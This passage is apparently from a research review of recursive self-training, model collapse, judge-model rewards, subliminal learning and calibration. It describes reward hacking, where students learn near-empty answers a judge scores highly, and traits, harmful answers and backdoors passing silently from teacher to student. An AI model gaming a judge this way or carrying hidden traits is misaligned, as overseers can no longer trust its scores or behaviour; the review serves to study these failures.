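The error is bounded, but its total of $1.64v$ is higher than the $v$ that the developer would get by fitting the original batch once and ignoring the synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

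To improve over the rounds, the model needs new real data, and the amount depends on the task and the method. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied how well a learner can estimate an average when part of each new batch is synthetic and it can't distinguish that part from the real data. The squared error after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, as with real data, if at most half of each batch is synthetic, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ if three quarters is. For a simple classification task, they prove that the usual method, which picks the rule that best fits all the labels so far, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Other methods can still find the correct rule at any level of contamination, but the proof ignores how much computation they require.

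Real data can also reach a model indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) analyses groups of models that train on one another's outputs. In its theory, a model's error stays under control if every model that feeds into it has some path back to a reliable source.

### Random draws that repeat

In these theories, errors accumulate too slowly to explain experiments in which language models began repeating phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one such rapid loss of variety to the random number generator.

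Their models generated text with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number $q_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$. A developer can fix these draws by setting a seed, the number that starts the random generator. If the whole batch shares one seed, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 in every prompt and its draw is $q = 0.05$. vLLM then picks it with probability $e^{-0.05 \times 0.9/0.1} \approx 0.64$, so it appears in about 64% of the texts instead of 10%.

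Training on those texts raises the token's probability. If the next round uses the same seed, the random draw that favored the token is repeated with the token now more probable, so the model picks it even more often. Each text on its own was an exact sample from the model as it was when the first round began, but the texts in the batch were not independent of one another, and the errors no longer average out over the rounds.

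Liu and Han tracked the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. The table shows this fraction after three rounds for two StableLM models, both of which started at 0.98 or above.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the batch, the same every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for the batch, new every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per prompt, the same every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
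| One per prompt, new every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of shared and repeated draws caused the rapid loss. By then, part of the damage was in the weights. When the 1.6-billion-parameter model from the first row generated text with separate seeds, 46% of its outputs still contained the dominant phrase. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

The study checked only one published pipeline, so it does not show that repeated seeds caused the well-known earlier collapses. That pipeline also used one seed for each whole batch and reused its seeds, and in one of its released datasets, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. Developers have little reason to risk repeating seeds, since giving each prompt its own seed takes no extra compute.

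Separate seeds did not make the loop safe either. Five of the eight models still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three rounds.

### Larger models and billions of tokens

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models can improve by training on their own text. It used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and continued its pretraining on them. For the runs in which the model wrote from an empty prompt, the table shows its average score on six benchmarks and its perplexity on the original corpus (the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so lower is better).

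| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus gave similar results. The only clear improvement is in the 13B model's perplexity in round 1, which contradicts the paper's statement that perplexity never improved. But in a separate measurement of the same two models in the paper, perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.50 to 10.60, so the improvement may be an error.

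Filtering the 7B model's text by perplexity didn't help much. The best of the three filters kept text of middling perplexity and left the average score where it started, at 59.9. In a control run on a billion tokens of real text with the same training settings, the 7B model's score rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3, so the generated text, rather than the learning rate or other settings, seems to have caused the decline. GPT-4o rated the original text better than the 7B model's text in 86% of comparisons in round 1 and 98% in round 3.

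Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported cases of self-improvement succeeded because of what people built into the pipeline. The zero-gradient argument supports only half of this conclusion. Plain self-generated text carries no average signal towards better answers, so there is no reason to expect a gain, but the argument does not imply a loss. The study found a small decline of 1 to 2 points over three rounds. It varied the prompts and the filters but not the sampling or the number of passes, so it does not show how much of the decline better sampling could prevent.

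### Ignoring the tokens a model already knows

In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated cross-entropy, a loss that ignores tokens with a predicted probability above 0.9, as a defence against collapse. They had noticed that a fine-tuned model is more confident on text it generated than on unseen text, so ignoring these tokens should remove more of the training signal from synthetic text than from real text.

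The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models of about a billion parameters through six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added one new portion of real text. Real text's share of the data fell from 100% to 50%, 33% and finally about a sixth. They tested the model on facts from the first portion, which had been rewritten at every stage. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations. With the truncated loss, it took about three generations to fall below 75%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 2.3 times, but its conclusion reports 1.7 times.

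The benchmark scores suggest a less dramatic effect. The table shows averages for the models trained on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Loss | Real text only | After five rounds of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Cross-entropy | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama | Truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemma | Cross-entropy | 67.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemma | Truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% |

The truncated loss already scored higher than cross-entropy when models were trained only on real text, but on this measure it did not slow the decline. Llama lost 6.5 points with cross-entropy and 6.7 with truncation. On a second dataset, which added mathematics and common-sense questions, the truncated loss's lead for Llama grew from 1.8 to 2.6 points.

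The models also trained for ten epochs at each stage, although the team kept the best checkpoint. Since repeated passes caused most of the sharpening in Qwen3-1.7B, the truncated loss may partly be repairing damage from the training schedule. A comparison with a single pass would test this and take less compute than the original experiment.

### Removing noise and losing signal

Self-training can also help. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, by Wu and colleagues, gives a proof for linear regression that separates the benefit from the harm. In their setting, an initial model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from the previous model's predictions on new inputs, with no noise added and none of the original labels.

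Retraining a model on its own answers changes it only if there are more features than examples. Otherwise, each new model recovers its predecessor exactly. When there are too few examples for that, each refit keeps only the part of the old model that the new inputs happen to cover. Noise points in random directions, so the refits remove it quickly. Most of the true signal survives each round if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot.

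Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs along the signal direction (it is 1 in every other direction), $r^2$ the strength of the signal, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, and $\tau$ the ratio of features to examples minus 1. Each fit, including the first, keeps on average a share $k = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal. The error from lost signal after $t$ rounds is

$$B_t = r^2 s\,(1-k^{t+1})^2$$

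and the error from noise and the random choice of inputs follows

$$V_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{1}{1+\tau}\,V_{t-1} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^{2t+2}$$

The total error is the sum of the two. With $s = 25$, $r^2 = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, the formulas give these values.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
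|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 10.04 | 10.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.05 | 3.12 |

Five rounds give the lowest total error, and further rounds mostly remove signal. If the initial labels are much cleaner, with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, total error rises from 0.17 to 0.24 in the first round, so the best choice is not to self-train.

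Language models usually train on sampled text, which adds new noise in every round, while in the theory each model trains on the previous model's exact predictions. The theory's optimal number of rounds therefore doesn't carry over to language models, but how much a model gains plausibly still depends on where it starts. A model that starts with many random errors has more to gain than one that has already averaged them out over a large corpus.

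### Why the results conflict

The presence of real data explains the sharpest contrast in the results. The TinyStories models got worse when synthetic text replaced the original stories, but not when it was added to them. The *FORTIFAI* experiments fall between these two cases because they added real text at every stage but regenerated all the older text. The model forgot the facts it was supposed to remember because it had no clean copy of them.

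The effect of filtering depends on the information the filter adds. Perplexity and confidence come from the model itself, and filters based on them mostly favour text that the model already finds likely or unlikely. That may be why these filters did little for OLMo-2 and seemed to sharpen Qwen3-1.7B. A majority vote also comes from the model, but it combines several answers, which can cancel random errors. A filter that checks answers against an outside source can add knowledge that the model lacks.

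The number of passes also varied, from one in *Break Step* to ten in *FORTIFAI*. Liu and Han usually started each round from a fresh copy of the base model, while training of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2 started from the weights of the previous round. In one StableLM test with separate seeds, carrying the weights forward made almost no difference over the first three rounds.

Different measurements can lead to opposite conclusions, even within one experiment. Five rounds of training barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, but its confidence shifted and its surest answers got worse. In *Break Step*, nearly all of Granite-3.3-2B's four-word sequences remained unique, although 93% of its outputs in round 3 contained long runs of symbols. Perplexity under another model revealed the problem at once. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation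 Calibration*, found a similar measurement problem in an image generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of typical-looking bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. A language model could likewise keep answering questions on a rare subject while its answers move further from what experts would say, and counting the answers per subject would not reveal the change.

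## Labels written by judge models and other models

Telling whether a model's answers are getting better or worse requires reading them, not just counting them. Developers increasingly leave this to a judge model and use its verdicts as training labels. Unlike the model's own confidence, a judge can supply knowledge that the model lacks. But training on its labels also passes on the judge's mistakes and, in some experiments, preferences that a person reading the data would not notice.

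### Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early pipeline, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, whose scores become the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and still labelled answers for helpfulness, but the labels for harmlessness came from a model.

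Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the two answers as soft labels. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, these probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and training worked better when the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Like label smoothing, this stops training from pushing the two answers' scores apart indefinitely.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Some of that gain may come from length, because the answers became more than twice as long and judge models tend to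 favour long answers.

Laboratories now use such labels routinely. In Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3, an older Qwen model scores answers against a reference answer. In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model compares its own answers using written criteria, and the judge is continually updated using tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists Constitutional AI alongside human feedback. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe judge models as one of two methods that now account for much of post-training. The other is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

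The early essay *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* warned that training a model on its own outputs and judgments could worsen its existing faults. It acknowledged that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. It argued for having a model write criticisms and a person make the final decision, which is slower but keeps the model from controlling its own training data.

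### Independent and shared errors

A common defence against a judge's mistakes is to use several judges and take a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is also right 80% of the time. If they give identical verdicts on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. Eleven fully independent judges would reach 98.8%, but with half of the questions shared they reach only 89.4%, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90%.

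Judge models are likely to share mistakes, since many of them learned from similar web text and from each other's outputs. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* that training on other models' outputs can give a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make models perform more alike on shared tasks. A panel of judges from different companies may therefore be less independent than it looks.

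The overlap is probably greatest when the judge and the model in training are closely related. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own text showed a stronger bias. Training can increase this bias. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues in which models trained on their own outputs became more fluent but also preferred their own writing more strongly.

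A judge can also favour text that it did not write. In 2025 Li and colleagues introduced the term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards student models trained on data from a related model. The judge and the model that generated the data may be the same, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. This bias can mislead a developer who compares two training sets, because the set generated by the model related to the judge will seem to produce the better student.

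### How optimisation finds a judge's errors

A judge that is almost always right about a model's current answers can still be a bad reward, because training changes which answers the model gives. Suppose 49% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.9, 50% are wrong and score 0.3, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 0.95 because they have a feature that the judge mistakenly rewards. Before training, the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 98% of pairs.

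The table shows the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for three values of $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| $\beta$ | Correct | Ordinary wrong answers | Answers that fool the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.94 |

Accuracy almost doubles and then falls to half its starting value, while the judge's score rises throughout. Adding two more judges that make the same error would not change any number in the table. If the two added judges instead gave the deceptive answers 0.3, the average score for those answers would fall to 0.52, and training would then make them rarer. Corrections for random label noise do not help, because the judge makes this error every time.

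Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in 2022, with models that are now very old. A large reward model stood in for human raters, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and a language model trained against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, for example, the score rises until $d$ is about 10 and is back at its starting level at about 28. A KL penalty limited how far the model moved, but did not give it a better score at the same distance.

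### High scores for empty answers

The near-empty answers mentioned earlier, from *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, are a more recent case. Small students wrote Python programs to solve school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen3-8B, read each program without running it and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The reward came from the probabilities of those two words:

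$$s = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge 0.35\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Before training, the judge scored a correct program above a wrong one in 88% of pairs from GSM8K and 93% from SVAMP, two sets of word problems. But some student models trained on the judge's reward alone soon left the space after the question empty or returned a bare number, and the judge scored these answers much higher than sensible programs with wrong results. The earlier tests did not reveal this problem because they used programs from the untrained student, which presumably included few empty ones.

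Two patches only partly prevented training from collapsing. One told the student to show its full reasoning, and the other gave no reward to programs shorter than four lines. With these patches, every answer sometimes scored zero and training still collapsed. They also lowered accuracy in runs that had been going well. Adding rewards from correct labels on a separate set of questions worked better. The table gives accuracy for two students, Galactica-125M and CodeGen-350M.

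| Source of the reward | Galactica, GSM8K | Galactica, SVAMP | CodeGen, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 30.5% | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| Judge, on unlabelled questions | 33.1% | 44.5% | Collapsed |
| Both | 35.1% | 47.0% | 41.8% |

The judge's apparent advantage over correct labels on GSM8K comes from having more data. It graded answers to about 385,000 questions, while only 7,356 questions had correct labels. When both rewards used the same GSM8K questions, the trained model scored 29.2% with the judge's reward and 30.5% with correct labels. A judge is so most useful when there are many questions but few have known answers, and a modest set of correct labels can keep it from failing badly.

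How the reward is computed from the judge's output matters as much as the choice of judge. Gemma 3 12B ranked 85% of the GSM8K pairs correctly when its reward came from "Yes" and "No". When the reward was the average probability it gave to the tokens of the student's program, it ranked only 49.5% correctly, no better than chance. On competition problems, the average-probability reward ranked only 37% of pairs correctly, so training on it would have favoured wrong solutions.

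### Errors in what a model asks

In a common pipeline, a model reads part of a document, writes questions about it and answers them, and another model trains on the pairs. The training set can misrepresent the document even if every answer is correct, because it leaves out passages that the first model asked no questions about.

Suppose a model writes 40 questions about a document of 20 paragraphs. If it chooses paragraphs at random, each has a 13% chance of getting no questions. If half of the questions are about one eye-catching paragraph, the chance rises to 34% for each of the others. No check on the answers would reveal that a paragraph had been skipped.

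In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced generated questions back to the sentences that supported them in three collections of documents, including medical records and research papers. The questions soon covered 75% to 94% of the text, depending on the collection and model, but later questions mostly returned to the same passages. Using five types of prompt, such as requests for summaries or practical uses, did not solve this because different prompts often led to the same passages. Between 0.6% and 13% of the generated items, depending on the model and collection, had no reliable support in the text.

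Formatting affected which paragraphs the questions were about. The researchers put a banner above paragraphs that had attracted little attention, calling them the most important in the excerpt, and left their text unchanged. The share of questions about those paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

In a harsher test, they scattered copies of meaningless web code through the documents to imitate what poor cleaning leaves behind. They tested six models from three families and two methods for steering the models back to the real text.

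| Method | One research paper | Medical records | Collection of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompts | 85% | 53% | 62% |
| Four different questions per request | 75% | 32% | 43% |
| A fixed target sentence for each question | 53% | 17% | 18% |

The figures are the share of questions about the inserted code, and they depend heavily on the number of copies. The pipeline samples short, overlapping excerpts, and with 30 copies, more than half of the excerpts contained at least half of a copy. A single leftover tag would do far less damage. Still, taking the choice of topic away from the model helped on all three collections, but it lost questions that connect several sentences. Alimaskina and colleagues measured only the training data, so the effect on a trained model's knowledge remains unknown.

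The answering model can also mistake text in a document for an instruction and follow it, which puts the resulting behaviour into the training data. Removing instruction-like passages before either model reads the document greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

### Subliminal learning

Anyone who reads the data can see biased questions and empty answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported a problem that is harder to see. A teacher model with a system prompt saying that it loved owls continued sequences of numbers, and a filter removed every reply that was not a plain list of numbers. A student that started as the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, but without the prompt, then trained on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards.

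The effect went beyond animals. When the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, the student gave some too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong with them.

A short calculation shows why this can happen when the two models start from the same weights. Call those weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's be $\theta_0 + \epsilon v$, where $v$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $\epsilon J v$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta\epsilon J^\top J v$. The part of this movement along $v$ is proportional to

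$$v^\top J^\top J v = \|Jv\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student either moves towards the trait or does not move, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small training step.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its preference for owls is their sum. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1. If the number it writes is twice the first weight plus the second, that number rises by 0.3. Training a student with the same structure to write the higher number, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises its weights by 0.06 and 0.03, so its preference for owls rises by 0.09. In an unrelated model, whether the preference rises or falls is a matter of chance. If that model's number is the first weight minus twice the second, the same training changes its weights by 0.03 and −0.06, and its preference for owls falls by 0.03.

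This explains why a shared starting model matters, though real training takes many steps and usually learns from sampled text instead of exact outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the need for one by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, with three animals in each direction. Five of the six results were close to or below the rate before training. The sixth, a preference for dogs, rose from 11.9% to 13.2%, a much smaller change than the effects within one model. The paper concludes that the preferences did not transfer between the two models.

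### What later studies changed

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central finding and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians. The effect varied in strength with the trait, the task and the model, and some models did not show it. Transfer was stronger when fewer numbers were allowed, even though a smaller set of numbers can carry less information.

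Students do not always acquire the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher had one of 30 favourite colours, and students often moved towards a similar colour, sometimes more than towards the teacher's own. A developer who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that much of the signal carrying a teacher's traits comes from rare "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer. Other work found that a teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. This suggests a way to predict which traits will transfer. In the OLMo and Qwen experiments,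 traits that the researchers could not induce by adding the teacher's vector did not transfer through numbers.

A fixed vector does not explain all of the transfer from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a student on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at counting letters. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best vector reached only 48.8%. The paper also reports the transfer of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. In every case, the student was worse than its teacher at the task or showed the behaviour less.

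Two disputes affect how widely these results apply. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in open-weight models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small digit classifier trained without it. A shared starting model may not always be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Varied prompts give a trait more chances to appear in the wording, where any model could learn it.

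### A hidden preference in the judge's scores

In those studies the student trains on the teacher's text or probabilities. Kim and Choi asked whether a trait can spread when the student trains only on scores for its own writing. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to have a favourite animal. It supplied only the reward, which was the probability it assigned to each list. A rule kept animal names out of the lists.

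To separate the trait from everything else that training changes, they ran each student twice, with judges that favoured different animals. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

$$\Delta B \propto \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the score of list $c$ relative to the others in its group, and $k(c)$ is how much more likely the list becomes when the student moves towards the first animal.

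| List | $k$ | Relative score, elephant judge | Relative score, tiger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

In this invented example, both judges prefer lists 1 and 3 to lists 2 and 4, so their verdicts look nearly the same. But the sum is +0.08 for the elephant judge and −0.08 for the tiger judge, and the two students diverge.

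Kim and Choi detected such a drift in 17 of 48 experiments, two of which they had excluded before applying a judge. The judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, each animal was associated with a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. The drift disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

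The drift was small, typically changing the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%, and in several experiments the students' actual choices hardly changed. Prompts saying that the judge hated an animal often produced a similar number bias to prompts saying that it loved one, so some of what spreads is an association with the animal rather than a preference for it. The reward also differs from that of most judge models, which write a verdict or a score. Kim and Choi nevertheless report that judges made to favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers changed the students' answers in some settings.

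They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. This is a practical reason to use an unrelated judge, as is the smaller overlap in errors, but a few dozen runs could have missed an effect.

### Traits over repeated rounds

Roe and colleagues tested whether traits that pass from one model to the next can grow with each generation. They studied seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They first fine-tuned a model on examples of the trait. In each later round, the newest model wrote answers or documents, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a run as amplification if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth round or later.

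Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. In chat training, growth was sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew from 24 starting examples but faded from 26. When the researchers reran the later rounds from the same starting model, changing only the random seed, optimism grew in none of ten repeats and sycophancy grew in five of ten. The growing trait usually ruined the text as well, and the most optimistic model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

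Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when Roe and colleagues used preference training instead. Each round of DPO continued from the latest weights, with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Continued imitation without the preference pairs did not have the same effect. This fits the earlier calculation that a model imitating its own exact samples gets no average push in any direction, whereas these pairs push it away from the original model every time.

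Suppose 10% of a model's answers show a trait, and each round of DPO multiplies the odds by $e$. If every round continues from the last, the share reaches 94% after five rounds. If every round restarts from the original model and multiplies the odds by the same factor, the share stays at 23%. In the experiments, restarting removed nearly all of the growth. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait still grew but stopped after the second round.

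The problem is also hardest to notice in continued DPO, because the judge's coherence scores often stayed high even though sentences became shorter. A company that repeatedly updates a chatbot on users' preferences does something similar if users like flattery. Restarting each time is an awkward remedy because it also discards useful changes that the model does not relearn from the new data. The experiments used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and one judge model, so they provide little evidence about how quickly amplification would occur in full-scale training.

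### Gender bias in generated biographies

Unlike these planted traits, a social bias is present in the model from the start. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 real biographies, balanced across 28 professions, and then on biographies that it generated. Each generated text began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. The main measure is the gap between how often the model correctly recognises a profession for men and for women. In one version, training continued from the previous round's weights, and in the other it restarted each time.

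| Round | Gender gap, continued | MMLU, continued | Gender gap, restarted | MMLU, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 17.5 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 17.4 | 40.3% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 14.2 | 39.9% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 17.9 | 39.1% |

The gap widened in the first round, before general ability changed, which supports the paper's claim that bias can grow before other damage appears. The gap tended to follow existing stereotypes, with nurses becoming easier to recognise as women and professors as men.

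The claim that general performance stayed comparatively stable is weaker. With continued training, the model lost ten points on MMLU. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the fall mainly reflects increasingly predictable text. The bias measures also gave conflicting results. The model's score on one test of gender stereotypes roughly doubled, while its score on another ended slightly closer to neutral than it began. When the model wrote biographies from three examples instead of an opening, the gap under continued training rose to 18.8 and then returned to 13.5, by which time the model's MMLU score was near chance.

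The restarted runs in the table fit the pattern Roe and colleagues found, since most of the increase came in the first round and later rounds moved up and down without a clear trend. But with biographies written from examples, the gap also grew under restarting, from 16.4 in the first round to 18.9 in the last. Stereotypes may persist through imitation better than a planted persona because they are present in so much of what the model has learned, whereas some of the personas came from a few dozen examples.

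## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted after training

Users rely on a model's confidence to decide whether to check an answer, and developers use it to filter and weight the labels for the next training run. Both uses require confidence to match accuracy. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, can make that match worse even when every training label is correct.

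Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. If texts to which a model assigns high probability appeared less often than predicted, scaling down their probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training removes the mismatch. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument and reprints a plot from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The plot shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

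A well-calibrated model can still make errors. A pretrained model learns that a sentence about someone's birthday contains a date, but it may have no way to determine which one. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound implying that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual rewards discourage it.

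### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday scores about 0.003 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

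In reinforcement learning, each rollout is valued by comparing its reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that of eight rollouts, one guesses correctly, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess gets a value of 0.875, while the wrong answers and the abstentions all get −0.125. If no rollout is correct, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstentions are therefore never rewarded directly.

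Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining exactly when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle value as 2.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at $t = 0.5$ and to lose 0.6 at $t = 0.75$. Few tests are scored this way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong, and none gives full credit for admitting ignorance.

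*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to preference training. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. Replacing right-or-wrong grading with human judgement therefore does not remove the problem.

Rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. The model could add to every answer that it is only 5% sure, and its reward would be the same. Because this reward doesn't push stated confidence up or down, overconfidence must come from somewhere else, such as the confident style of the training text or the sharpening of the model's probabilities.

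### Frontier models that answer too often

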